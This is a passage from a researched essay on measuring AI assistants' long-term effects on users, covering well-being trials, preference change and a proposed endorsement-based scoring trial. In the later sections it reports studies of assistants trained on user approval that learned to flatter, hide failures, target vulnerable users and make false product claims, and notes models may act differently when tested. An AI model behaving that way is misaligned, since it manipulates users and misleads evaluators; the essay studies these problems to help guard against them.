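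Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week the researchers asked people how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and ratings averaged six points higher for the warmer versions. Sadness rose over the month with all versions, but faster with the warmer ones, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same period, people felt less understood by the chatbot. Those who had used the warmer versions also ended the month about six points more interested in AI companionship.

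People feel sad at parting from friends who are good for them, so sadness at parting from a chatbot is not in itself a bad sign. To look for something closer to dependence, Kirk and colleagues tracked how each person's enjoyment and sadness changed. Both rose for 45% of participants. For another 23%, sadness rose while enjoyment fell, and they seemed to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That share means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would show this pattern if both measures rose or fell by chance. The randomized comparison, which is better evidence, found that about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warmer version instead of a colder one.

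A month with the warmer versions brought no measurable benefit to health. Emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and general well-being, was within about 0.05 SD of its level with the colder versions. Social health, which covered loneliness and social contact, did not differ significantly either. Mood improved more after conversations with the warmer versions, but this advantage shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics.

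That last result may reflect a benefit of the political conversations. Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who talked with the chatbot only once and answered questions a month later. Compared with them, people who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health, and people who discussed their feelings had about the same emotional health. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than those within the trial.

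Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial with 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Their first analysis, released in 2025, suggested that voice might reduce loneliness and dependence. In the updated results, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes regardless of condition.

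The finding about heavy use comes from a randomized trial, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the required minimum. Heavy and light users may therefore have already differed in ways that explain the finding. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of using one.

### Six months and a year

The longest studies rely on surveys of people who already use AI. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) describes a survey of Claude users, whose answers the company compared with their usage records. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), 2,192 people answered in March 2026 and 624 of them answered again in September. Just under 70% said their life was going well or very well, about the same share as in the general public.

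How much people used Claude had little connection with their well-being, but how deliberately they used AI had a stronger one. Anthropic measured deliberate use by asking whether people used AI on purpose and felt in control of their use. According to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese digest of the report, people who scored higher on deliberate use did better on all four measures of well-being (life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships). The strongest correlation was with self-knowledge, at 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation.

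Deliberate use may help people, but someone who already knows what she wants is also likely to use an assistant more deliberately, and a good mood on the day of the survey could improve both answers. The lack of a connection with time spent is also hard to interpret. If unhappy people turned to Claude more often and it made them somewhat happier, heavy and light users could end up with similar scores even though Claude had helped.

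People's sense of their own capability was the only one of the four measures that fell significantly over the six months, from an average of 4.21 to 4.12. Among those aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27, three times as much. Yet 80% of the people Anthropic interviewed about skills said they had improved a skill or learned a new one. Both can be true of a programmer who builds more than ever but doubts he could do it alone. Of the new skills people described, 69% involved relying on AI.

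The study had no comparison group, so the fall in capability could have other causes, such as a worse job market for young people. Only 28% of the original participants answered in September, so disappointed users may be underrepresented.

Companion chatbots raise the same difficulty over a longer period. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. The most intensive chatbot users at the start tended to remain heavy users, and to use chatbots more for companionship and confide in them more. People who were more involved with chatbots at the follow-up had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for their well-being at the start.

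The differences were small. A person whose initial use was one standard deviation (SD) more intensive would be expected to score about 0.03 SD lower a year later because of continued heavy use. Zhang and colleagues found that time with other people explained most of the connection, since heavier users spent less time with others and people who did so felt worse. In a deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, which makes this explanation more plausible for assistants in general.

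But the later measurements of chatbot use, time with people and well-being all came from the same survey. Suppose a man moves to a new city in the eighth month. He sees fewer friends, feels low and talks to a chatbot in the evenings. His answers would fit the theory that chatbots displace human company, even though the move came first and the chatbot may even have helped. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make the general point that when a user becomes isolated, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, responding to it, or both. Knowing that one change came before another doesn't show that the first caused the second, because something else may have caused both.

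### Benefits that people describe

Average well-being is a poor measure of large benefits that few people receive. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic interviewed Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. An American freelancer said that Claude had put together their medical history and led them to a correct diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones. If the diagnosis is right, the freelancer has good reason to endorse that conversation later. But if one user in 1,000 gained as much, the average score on a well-being questionnaire would hardly change.

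Others had mixed feelings. An Israeli lawyer said that AI saved time on reviewing contracts but wondered whether using it was making them lose the ability to read by themselves. The lawyer could already see the time saved, but any loss of ability might take years to appear.

These accounts show that large benefits occur, but they don't establish how common those benefits are. Anthropic interviewed only its own users, using an AI interviewer, which may have encouraged some people to be frank and others to be polite.

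Companion chatbots have some evidence in their favor too. Li and colleagues cite studies in which people felt less lonely immediately after using one, on repeated occasions over a week. Such relief can be worth having even if it does not last, as Maria's evening of funny videos was. The studies of longer use do not contradict this short-term relief, but they give reason to doubt that it adds up to better social health.

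### The question that is missing

The longer studies tend to ask about people's lives, while questions about the assistant's own influence come much sooner:

| Study | Time of the last survey | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | After the fifth daily session | Regret about what they shared and decided |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Two to three weeks | Whether the advice made them feel better |
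| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | The conversations, their attachment and their health |
| Anthropic | Six months | Their lives, abilities and relationships |
| Zhang and colleagues | About a year | Their use of chatbots and their well-being |

Researchers have rarely asked people months later whether they endorse what an assistant did to their beliefs, decisions or habits. If an assistant talks a woman out of moving abroad in March and she says in September that her life is going well, her answer doesn't show whether she is glad the assistant changed her mind. She may have forgotten the conversation or now think of the decision as entirely her own.

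Anthropic's interviews about skills come closest to showing later outcomes, because people described changes in themselves that they connected with AI. But knowing that someone has lost a skill doesn't show whether they mind. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Most sailors would probably accept that trade, but a lawyer who fears losing the ability to read unaided might not.

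## When the system changes the person who judges it

Sailors with GPS may accept the loss of their old skill partly because they have stopped caring about it. An assistant can also cause a preference shift, a change in what its users want, and their later approval may then reflect that change more than the quality of the service. The case for trusting later judgment assumed that the experience being judged did not itself produce the verdict. Applied strictly, that assumption would also rule out trusting the gratitude of students whom a good teacher has changed.

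### A drug, some grapes and a year of string quartets

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning after that, you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit promises you a lifelong supply. If a good life were one with the most satisfied desires, he would be making your life better, because you would satisfy an intense desire every day and frustrate only a milder wish not to be an addict.

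Parfit finds that conclusion implausible. He proposes counting only global preferences, which concern a whole life or a part of one considered as a whole, and ignoring local preferences such as each morning's craving. Before the injection you would prefer not to become addicted, and afterwards you would always regret it.

The drug is therefore a strong objection to measuring success by engagement, which would count every dose as a success. Retrospective endorsement avoids this objection because the addict's later verdict is correct. Later judgment would fail only if the drug also made people glad to be addicted. Users would then report satisfaction no matter when they were surveyed.

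Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) deals with how people talk themselves out of wanting what they can't have. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour, so he no longer wants them and thinks he has lost nothing. Elster objects that the fox's preference can't justify keeping the grapes from him, since he formed it only because he couldn't have them. An assistant could have a similar effect. Suppose it summarizes books so well that a student stops reading whole ones, finds after two years that she can't concentrate on them, and decides that long books were never worth the trouble. Her contentment, though real, is poor evidence that the assistant served her well.

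Ruth, for example, finds string quartets tedious. An assistant guides her through a year of listening, and by the end she notices things in the music that she could not hear before and would be sorry to lose. The assistant produced her approval, just as the second ingredient produced the addict's. Yet Ruth seems a better judge of quartets than she was a year ago, because she can now hear what she is judging. The premise should exclude only some kinds of influence, but it is hard to identify them without simply approving of the changes one happens to like.

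### Why neither self is neutral

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, philosophers call an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and also changes their core preferences or goals. Falling in love for the first time can do both.

Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines a one-time chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. They are sincere, but they may love the life only because becoming vampires gave them a vampire's tastes, so their judgment may not be a reliable guide for you. You also know too little about the life to judge it yourself.

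The same difficulty affects Thaler and Sunstein's test of whether a nudge leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) illustrates an objection that Paul and Sunstein raised in 2019 with the example of a man who prefers to stay childless but adopts a child after a government nudge. He comes to love the child and is glad the government nudged him, so the nudge passes the test. But the government steered him toward a goal he didn't have, knowing that adopting would change the values he used to judge the outcome.

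His later self may also have different desires about his own desires. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had that very child, and that people's higher-order preferences can differ before and after such an experience. Frankfurt's question of whether someone wants to have the desires they have is therefore not a neutral way to judge between the earlier and later selves, because one experience can change both a person's desires and their desires about those desires.

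People might approve of their choice whichever option they took. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test then gives no unique answer, though a direct assessment of welfare might. Parfit gives a related example. He stays at home to read *King Lear* and never regrets it, but he would never have regretted going to a party either. If a lack of regret showed that a choice was the better one, each evening would be better than the other. Parfit suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. If he would be very glad to have read *King Lear* but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading the play was the better choice.

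Researchers could apply this idea by randomly assigning people to two versions of an assistant and asking each group how glad they are to have had their version. If both groups are equally glad, researchers cannot use their approval to choose between the versions. Even a clear difference would not show which version left people better off, because a version that was only better at making people glad would also get higher ratings, as the drug with the second ingredient would.

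Pettigrew also considers asking people both before and after. The man who adopted would have objected beforehand, so the nudge would fail this test. That seems right in his case, but Ruth might also have objected beforehand to a year of quartets, and then her case would fail too.

### A model in which tastes can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem mathematically. Engineers often model a system's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed function gives the result a reward. The system tries to maximize the total. Carroll and colleagues add the person's own state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. The reward for action *a*, which takes the world from state *s*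 to state *s*′, becomes

*R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

The same event can have a different value for a person after the system changes them. An instruction to maximize reward is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whose reward counts at each step.

Suppose Leo reads thrillers on an app. If the app leaves his tastes alone, each month is worth 6 to him, both by his present tastes and by the tastes he could acquire. If it replaces the thrillers with something new, each month is worth 3 by his old tastes and 9 by his new ones, which take a month to develop. Without the app's influence, his tastes would stay as they are. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and over six months they would give these results:

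| Objective | Whose tastes count | Leave tastes alone | Shift tastes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Leo's in each month | 36 | 48 | Shift |
| Final reward | Leo's at the end | 36 | 54 | Shift |
| Initial reward | Leo's at the start | 36 | 18 | Leave |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the app's influence | 36 | 18 | Leave |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leo's in each month, with no influence on them allowed | 36 | Not allowed | Leave |
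| Myopic reward | Leo's this month, ignoring the future | 6 | 3 | Leave |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | 36 | 18 or 54 | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous desirability | All the tastes he could have | 36 by both | 18 by old, 54 by new | Leave |

Final reward is closest to retrospective endorsement and to Altman's six-month test. Carroll and colleagues also compare it to the standard way of training assistants on human feedback, because people rate answers after seeing them. Final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people, since it gives no weight to the earlier self's opinion.

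Over a longer horizon, a system can earn more reward by changing the user's tastes. Under real-time reward, shifting Leo's tastes earns 3 over one month, compared with 6 for not shifting them. Both options earn 12 over two months, and shifting earns 21 to 18 over three. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of such models, a system will always shift tastes if the horizon is long enough and the average reward is higher after the shift. But a very short horizon gives a system no incentive to avoid clickbait, which loses the user's trust only later. When people judge the system after a longer wait, they know more about how things turned out, but the system has also had more time to change them.

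Relying on a person's initial tastes is also risky. If Leo already had the new tastes when the app first learned what he liked, the app would keep reinforcing them, even if he was starting to lose interest. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his initial ambition would persuade him to become a poet and to remain one.

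Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, unambiguous desirability, requires a system to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of tastes the person could have. Shifting Leo's tastes fails because he would be 3 a month worse off by his old tastes. Adding an occasional unfamiliar book to his thrillers instead would pass if the mixture was worth 6 by his old tastes and 8 by his new ones. Where no such compromise exists, the rule permits only doing nothing.

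Pettigrew's own approach combines the values of a person's different selves. If each self gets equal weight, Leo's options tie once his tastes have changed, because 3 + 9 equals 6 + 6. The decision then depends entirely on how much weight each self gets.

These calculations don't depend on what the new material is. Requiring both sets of tastes to agree protects Leo if the material is conspiracy theories, as in Carroll and colleagues' main example, but denies him an education if it is the great novels of the 19th century. Carroll and colleagues accept that a different story can make the same influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective.

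### Endorsement with safeguards

Kanwal and Tran consider unambiguous desirability too conservative, since doing nothing always passes. They would let a system improve people's estimated well-being within several limits. One of these is reflective endorsement:

*D*(*τ*; θ*T*) ≤ *ε*

Here *τ* is everything that happened, θ*T* is the person's preferences at the end, *D* measures how dissatisfied someone with those preferences would be with what happened, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction allowed. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would have preferred a readily available alternative.

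On its own, this limit has the same weakness as final reward, because Leo's new tastes would approve of whatever created them. Kanwal and Tran therefore add four more:

- Inner coherence limits the conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as short-term wants and lasting values.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system moves preferences away from the path they would have taken under some baseline.
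- Epistemic integrity requires that the system should not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a preference.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep more of a person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

These limits separate some of the cases. Conspiracy theories would fail on epistemic integrity, while novels could pass. Parfit's drug involves no false belief, but it would fail on inner coherence because the daily craving conflicts with a lasting wish to be cured. The second ingredient would remove that conflict, so the limits on influence and on lost options would have to rule the drug out.

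Bounded influence depends on the baseline. For an educational assistant, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor, which would allow far more change than comparing it with no teaching. They also accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline for someone already on a harmful path, such as addiction. They leave open how to measure each quantity and where to set the thresholds, so their proposal is a list of things to measure and not yet a usable score.

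### Evidence that assistants shift preferences

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) found that talking with an AI about feelings affects whom people want to talk to next. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of that choice, for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another.

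Of the people who talked with an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked with a person. The difference appeared both among people who had originally chosen AI and among those who had wanted a human.

However, the AI conversations may not have caused most of this gap. The group sizes Shi and colleagues report imply that about 68% of the AI group had chosen AI at the start, so the group's overall preference hardly changed. In the human group, the share fell from about 62%. Talking with a person apparently shifted preferences toward humans more than talking with an AI shifted them toward AI. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two questions were worded slightly differently and there was no group without a conversation.

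Some of the change may also be learning, since people found the AI more supportive than they had expected. Correcting a mistaken belief is different from acquiring new values. Those who wanted a human and got one found their partner less supportive than they had expected, but that partner was another paid participant, so the result may not apply to friends.

People rated conversations with AI above those with humans only if they had chosen AI beforehand. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it. If preferences acquired through use have the same effect, people who come to prefer AI could later rate an assistant higher even if its answers haven't improved.

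The month-long part of the study is better evidence that AI itself shifts preferences. Shi and colleagues drew on Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, in which participants used ChatGPT daily and the kinds of topic were randomly assigned. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both an AI and a human.

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
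|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Everyone used the same assistant for the same month, so the differences between the groups suggest that the kind of conversation mattered. The increase in choosing AI was significantly larger with personal and with open-ended topics than with non-personal ones. The fall in choosing humans differed significantly only between personal and non-personal topics.

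Participants said whom they would choose, but Shi and colleagues did not track whom they actually turned to. Participants' preferences changed even though the assigned topics had not significantly affected loneliness or time with other people. The results also don't show whether people welcomed the change.

One experiment shows how training could encourage unwelcome influence that no developer intended. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on approval from simulated users. The model learned to flatter, conceal failures and encourage harmful choices when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, it learned to target that group and behave properly with everyone else, so an average satisfaction score would hardly have revealed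 the problem.

Williams and colleagues used other AI models to filter bad conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The users were simulated and the model was small even for 2024, so the experiment shows what training on approval can reward but not how assistants behave in 2026.

### Checking a verdict that the system may have shaped

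Before people start using a system, researchers could ask them which changes in themselves they would accept. This would protect someone who never wants to become a conspiracy theorist, but it would also let people block changes out of ignorance. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off. Jonathan is now glad of the change and cannot imagine why anyone would use a phone while driving, but he might well have declined the warnings beforehand.

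Asking the earlier self about the change itself would help. Ruth may dislike quartets and still want to come to enjoy them, a kind of wish that Carroll and colleagues' model cannot represent directly. But other feeds and assistants may already have been shaping the earlier self's wishes for years.

Asking people again after a break should remove effects that depend on continued use, such as a passing mood. In Carroll and colleagues' conspiracy example, the person's original views return as soon as the system stops influencing him, so even a short break would work. In practice, beliefs can last much longer, as they did for the Claude users who kept believing conspiracy theories. Good changes, such as coming to love a child or developing an ear for music, also last, so a verdict that survives a break may come from a good change or a bad one. A break can also distort judgment, as it would for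 Parfit's addict, who could not assess the drug properly two hours after a missed dose.

Evaluators can also tell people how the system influenced them and then ask again. They should give little weight to approval that disappears once people know the method. Pettigrew distinguishes between being glad of a choice and being glad that someone nudged you into it. If Leo learned that the app had hidden every critical review of his new favorite books, he might still love the books but object to the method.

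However, the operator may not know which of thousands of recommendations changed someone, and it can't disclose what it doesn't know. Some people may reject harmless influence because they dislike feeling manipulated. Others will approve of the influence whatever they learn about it. The adoptive father knows about the nudge and is still glad of it, while a committed conspiracy theorist may take the disclosure as more evidence of the conspiracy.

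Outside judges are useful because the system hasn't changed them, but for the same reason they may not understand the experience. Someone who has never become a vampire can't say what it is like, and someone who has may share the altered tastes. Sunstein suggests looking at what informed people choose when nobody has set a default for them. That could help with choosing a health plan, where the facts are available in advance, but much less with a transformative experience.

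Outsiders can at least check facts, such as whether a conspiracy took place or a drug damages the liver. To go further, they need a view of what is good for people regardless of what those people want. Parfit describes theories of this kind, which might list knowledge and the development of one's abilities as good, and deception and manipulation as bad. Such a list would separate Ruth's year of music from the drug. But whoever wrote it would then be deciding what is good for users, which Altman had wanted to leave to them.

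An evaluator who judges how a change came about, instead of its result, doesn't have to decide which self is right. The evaluator could check whether the system gave people true information and showed them alternatives, and whether they could question it or stop. Ruth's course could pass every check. The conspiracy feed would fail on truth, and the drug would fail, even with the second ingredient, because the addict can't easily stop. The evaluator could also start checking on the first day.

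A fair process can still lead to a bad result, as when an honest conversation persuades someone to take a job that makes her miserable. Some influence works without giving reasons, yet few people object to it. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets frighten smokers into quitting, and parents form their children's habits long before the children can weigh arguments. Gradual changes are also hard to detect by examining individual replies. In the ChatGPT trial, a reviewer might have found nothing wrong with any single personal conversation, but after 28 days of them, the share of people who would choose AI for personal issues had risen by almost 12 percentage points.

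## How an AI assistant could be scored

Li and colleagues point out that a sample of acceptable replies does not show that an assistant is safe for sustained use. Likewise, a score based on users' later judgment requires following those users over time. No established standard exists for such a score. The procedure described here combines methods that researchers have used separately, and nobody appears to have run all of them together.

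### The steps of a trial

1. Before using the assistant, each participant writes down a few aims, along with any changes in themselves that they would not want.
2. Chance decides which assistant, or which version of one, each participant gets. Nobody tells them which it is.
3. An outside organization asks participants whether they endorse their use of it after a day, a month and six months.
4. Everyone then gives up the assistant for two weeks and answers again.
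5. The organization shows participants their original aims and asks how far they got.
6. The developer keeps the survey away from the assistant and out of its training data.

Maria might write that she wants to speak Finnish with her husband's family by Christmas and doesn't want to lose touch with her friends. Each survey should show her these aims only after she has said whether she endorses her use of the assistant, because seeing an unmet aim could bias her answer. If she has dropped an aim, she should be asked why. She may have learned that it was a bad one, or the assistant may have led her away from it.

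The assistant should not see the list either. Akbulut and colleagues gave one group's model a summary of each person's intake survey, which suited a study of personalization. But in a scoring trial, an assistant that knew people's aims could keep congratulating them on their progress and win approval that ordinary users would not give.

Versions of an assistant are easiest to compare if they differ in only one respect, as when Kirk and colleagues made a single model warmer or colder. Participants will still notice some differences. In the same trial, people rated how well the chatbot remembered them at 84 out of 100 if it had a memory and 33 if it did not. But researchers can avoid revealing which version the developer hopes will win. They can also tell participants afterwards which version they had, as Akbulut and colleagues did.

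The two-week break repeats the method Zhao and colleagues used with ChatGPT users, and it has to come last because it could change later answers. One more survey after people return to the assistant would also be worthwhile, because some effects may take time to appear. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, abstainers felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group, by 0.18 SD on each measure, but these differences appeared only two weeks after the break ended.

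### What the score compares

The score at horizon *h* is a difference between two averages:

score(*h*) = mean endorsement with the assistant at *h* − mean endorsement in the comparison group at *h*

A comparison group shows how users would have fared otherwise. Its members could use another version of the assistant, a rival assistant or none, depending on the question. A developer choosing between two versions needs to compare only those two, while a user deciding whether to have an assistant at all needs a comparison with people who have none. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial that combined several comparisons by randomly assigning 1,400 Americans to an AI that flattered them, one that challenged them, a neutral one or no AI.

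People without an assistant cannot say whether they endorse using one, so both groups need a question such as "Are you glad about how you pursued your goals this month?" People are also counted in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stop using the assistant. Otherwise, a version of the assistant could score higher because dissatisfied users had left.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests two versions of an assistant on 1,000 people each and cannot wait longer than three months. All the figures are invented.

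| Measure | Version A | Version B | A minus B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up during conversations | 82% | 74% | +8 |
| Endorsement after a day | 79% | 75% | +4 |
| Endorsement after a month | 69% | 70% | −1 |
| Endorsement after three months | 58% | 66% | −8 |

Version A gets more thumbs-up ratings than version B but has lower endorsement at three months. The margin of error on the endorsement difference is about four points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps A recommends a course of action at once, while B first asks what the person has already tried. People may enjoy A's confidence but discover weeks later that its advice ignored something important. The score alone could not confirm this, but participants' answers about their aims might show where A's advice failed.

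### Reporting the results separately

Averaging A's lead on thumbs-up with its deficit at three months gives zero, which would make the versions look equally good. Any other single number would require weights, and reasonable people will choose different ones. This problem arose in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which ranked ten AI models on how they treated simulated users. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked second at avoiding harmful behavior when all conversations were weighted equally, and fourth when all sources of test questions were weighted equally.

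Researchers also need to separate results by type of request. If 6% of conversations concern personal guidance, as Anthropic found for Claude, a 20-point fall in endorsement of that guidance would lower the overall average by only 1.2 points. But testing many categories will produce some differences by chance, so researchers should name the most important categories before the trial starts.

For contested topics, researchers should score approval across divided groups separately. When people ask for a summary of the arguments over immigration, for example, researchers could show the answer to readers on both sides and record the approval of the less favorable side. A one-sided summary would then score badly even if the person who asked for it was delighted.

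That approval means little for private aims, such as Maria's Finnish. When Daniel asked for help with a letter to his brother, only his brother's opinion was worth adding to his own.

### How many people a trial needs

In a simple trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the 2 allows for chance variation in both groups.

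| Effect | A result of about this size | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | Fall in loneliness after two weeks without AI | 1,570 |
| 0.06 SD | Emotional gain from leaving Facebook before the 2020 election | 4,360 |
| 0.027 SD | Fall in polarization under five alternative feed rankings | 21,500 |

Switching between two versions of an assistant probably has a smaller effect than having an assistant at all, so a developer should plan for the lower rows. The eight-point gap in the invented example, about 0.17 SD, is unusually large, and 570 people per group would be enough to detect it.

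Real trials need more people than the formula gives. If 19% of a group told to avoid AI uses it throughout, a true effect of 0.10 SD will show up as about 0.08, and the requirement rises from 1,570 to about 2,370. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 19% of the abstainers who finished had broken the rule at least once, though many may have done so only briefly.

Dropout adds to the cost. Only 37% of the chatbot users surveyed by Zhang and colleagues answered again about a year later. At that rate, a trial would have to start with about 4,230 people per group to finish with 1,570. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had budgeted $20 for each person who installed its browser extension, but *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reports that advertising cost $50 to $90 per installation. At those prices, recruiting 8,460 people for two groups would cost roughly $420,000 to $760,000,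 before any payments to participants. A developer recruiting among its own users would avoid most of this expense.

Researchers can reduce the numbers by measuring people before the trial and more than once afterwards. Some of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between people, which a baseline survey reveals. Some comes from passing moods, which partly cancel out over several surveys. The formula becomes

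*n* = (15.7 ÷ *d*²) × [(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *m* − *r*²]

Here *m* is the number of follow-up surveys, *ρ* is the correlation between any two follow-ups, and *r* is the correlation between the baseline and each follow-up. If the outcome is life satisfaction and both correlations are 0.6, detecting an effect of 0.10 SD requires about 1,570 people per group with one follow-up and no baseline. Adding a baseline reduces that to about 1,000, and using three follow-ups with a baseline reduces it to about 590.

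A baseline survey helps less when the outcome is endorsement, because nobody can endorse an assistant before using it. The baseline can measure only related things, such as people's general satisfaction and how generously they rate other products. If those measures correlate with later endorsement at 0.3, a trial with three follow-up surveys would still need about 1,010 people per group. The follow-ups should be close together, perhaps within two weeks of the six-month mark, because averaging answers from the first day and the sixth month would hide the change the trial is meant to detect.

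### Replacing users with simulations

Simulated users cost far less than real ones. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues drew on 26 benchmarks to define 809 tests of behavior. There are 460 tests for good behavior, such as encouraging users to examine their own reasoning, and 349 for bad behavior, such as making value judgments for users. Software wrote three situations for each test, each with a teenage and an adult version. One AI model then played the user for up to six turns, often trying to make the tested model fail, and another judged the transcript. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations.

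The models showed the good behavior in 68.7% of conversations that tested for it and avoided the bad behavior in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated user was choosing between a secure job and a more promising one that meant moving. GPT-5.6 Terra first suggested ways to compare them, but it wrote "Turn down this offer" when the user demanded a definite answer.

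A developer could run such tests before releasing a model, without exposing anyone to harm. But Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe their measures as proxies for effects on people, and a real user might be glad six months later that the assistant had finally given a direct answer. The conversations also deliberately pressure the models, so the failure rates don't measure how often these problems arise in ordinary use. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

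The scoring has weaknesses too. The AI judge agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases where several outside experts rated the same conversations, but reviewers considered the example conversations an adequate test in only 20 of 33 assessments and were unsure about ten. All ten models failed every time on seven harmful behaviors related to planning, and the researchers want to check the scoring before attributing those failures to the models. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations but was also one of the models tested, and it finished just behind Terra, another OpenAI model. A judge from another company would make that ranking more convincing.

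In a simulation, unlike a trial, researchers can know what each person would have gained from the options they didn't choose. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) uses this to calculate individual regret for simulated travelers who receive suggestions about where to go. One of its recommenders makes no suggestion when the predicted regret is too high. However, the researchers chose the travelers' tastes. Finding out whether simulated results predict real endorsement would require testing the same assistants both in simulation and in trials with people.

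### Simulated hindsight

Simulation can also give an evaluator some hindsight before real consequences arrive. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to train shopping assistants. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution but, unlike the assistant, be unable to see the specifications. If training rewards high ratings given straight after the conversation, the assistant can succeed by falsely claiming that a television has 8K. In the alternative method, a separate model first simulates the purchase and reveals whether the television meets the shopper's needs. An evaluator, also an AI model, then rates the assistant, so false claims no longer help because they cannot change what the simulation reveals.

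The researchers then tested the two training methods with 200 people, who chose products, rated the assistant, learned whether their purchases met their requirements and rated it again:

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
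| Regret rate, from decisions to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' ratings were indistinguishable at first but clearly different after a few minutes of hindsight. This is good evidence for collecting ratings after the facts are known, at least when the facts are simple. For example, learning whether a television has 8K resolution does not change what the shopper wants.

The results of advice about leaving a job are much harder to simulate. The simulator would have to predict the new job, the person's reaction to it and any change in what they value. Liang and colleagues accept that more complex situations will need other forms of simulated hindsight. Their method removes an assistant's incentive to raise false hopes, but it doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicted that people are always glad to have confronted a relative, the assistant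 would learn to recommend confrontation.

### Predicting later answers from early ones

A developer could ask real users early and predict what they will say later, instead of simulating them. A surrogate index combines several short-term measurements into one such prediction. The developer would follow some users for six months, fit a model that predicts their final endorsement from measurements taken in their first few weeks, and apply that model to users in new, shorter trials.

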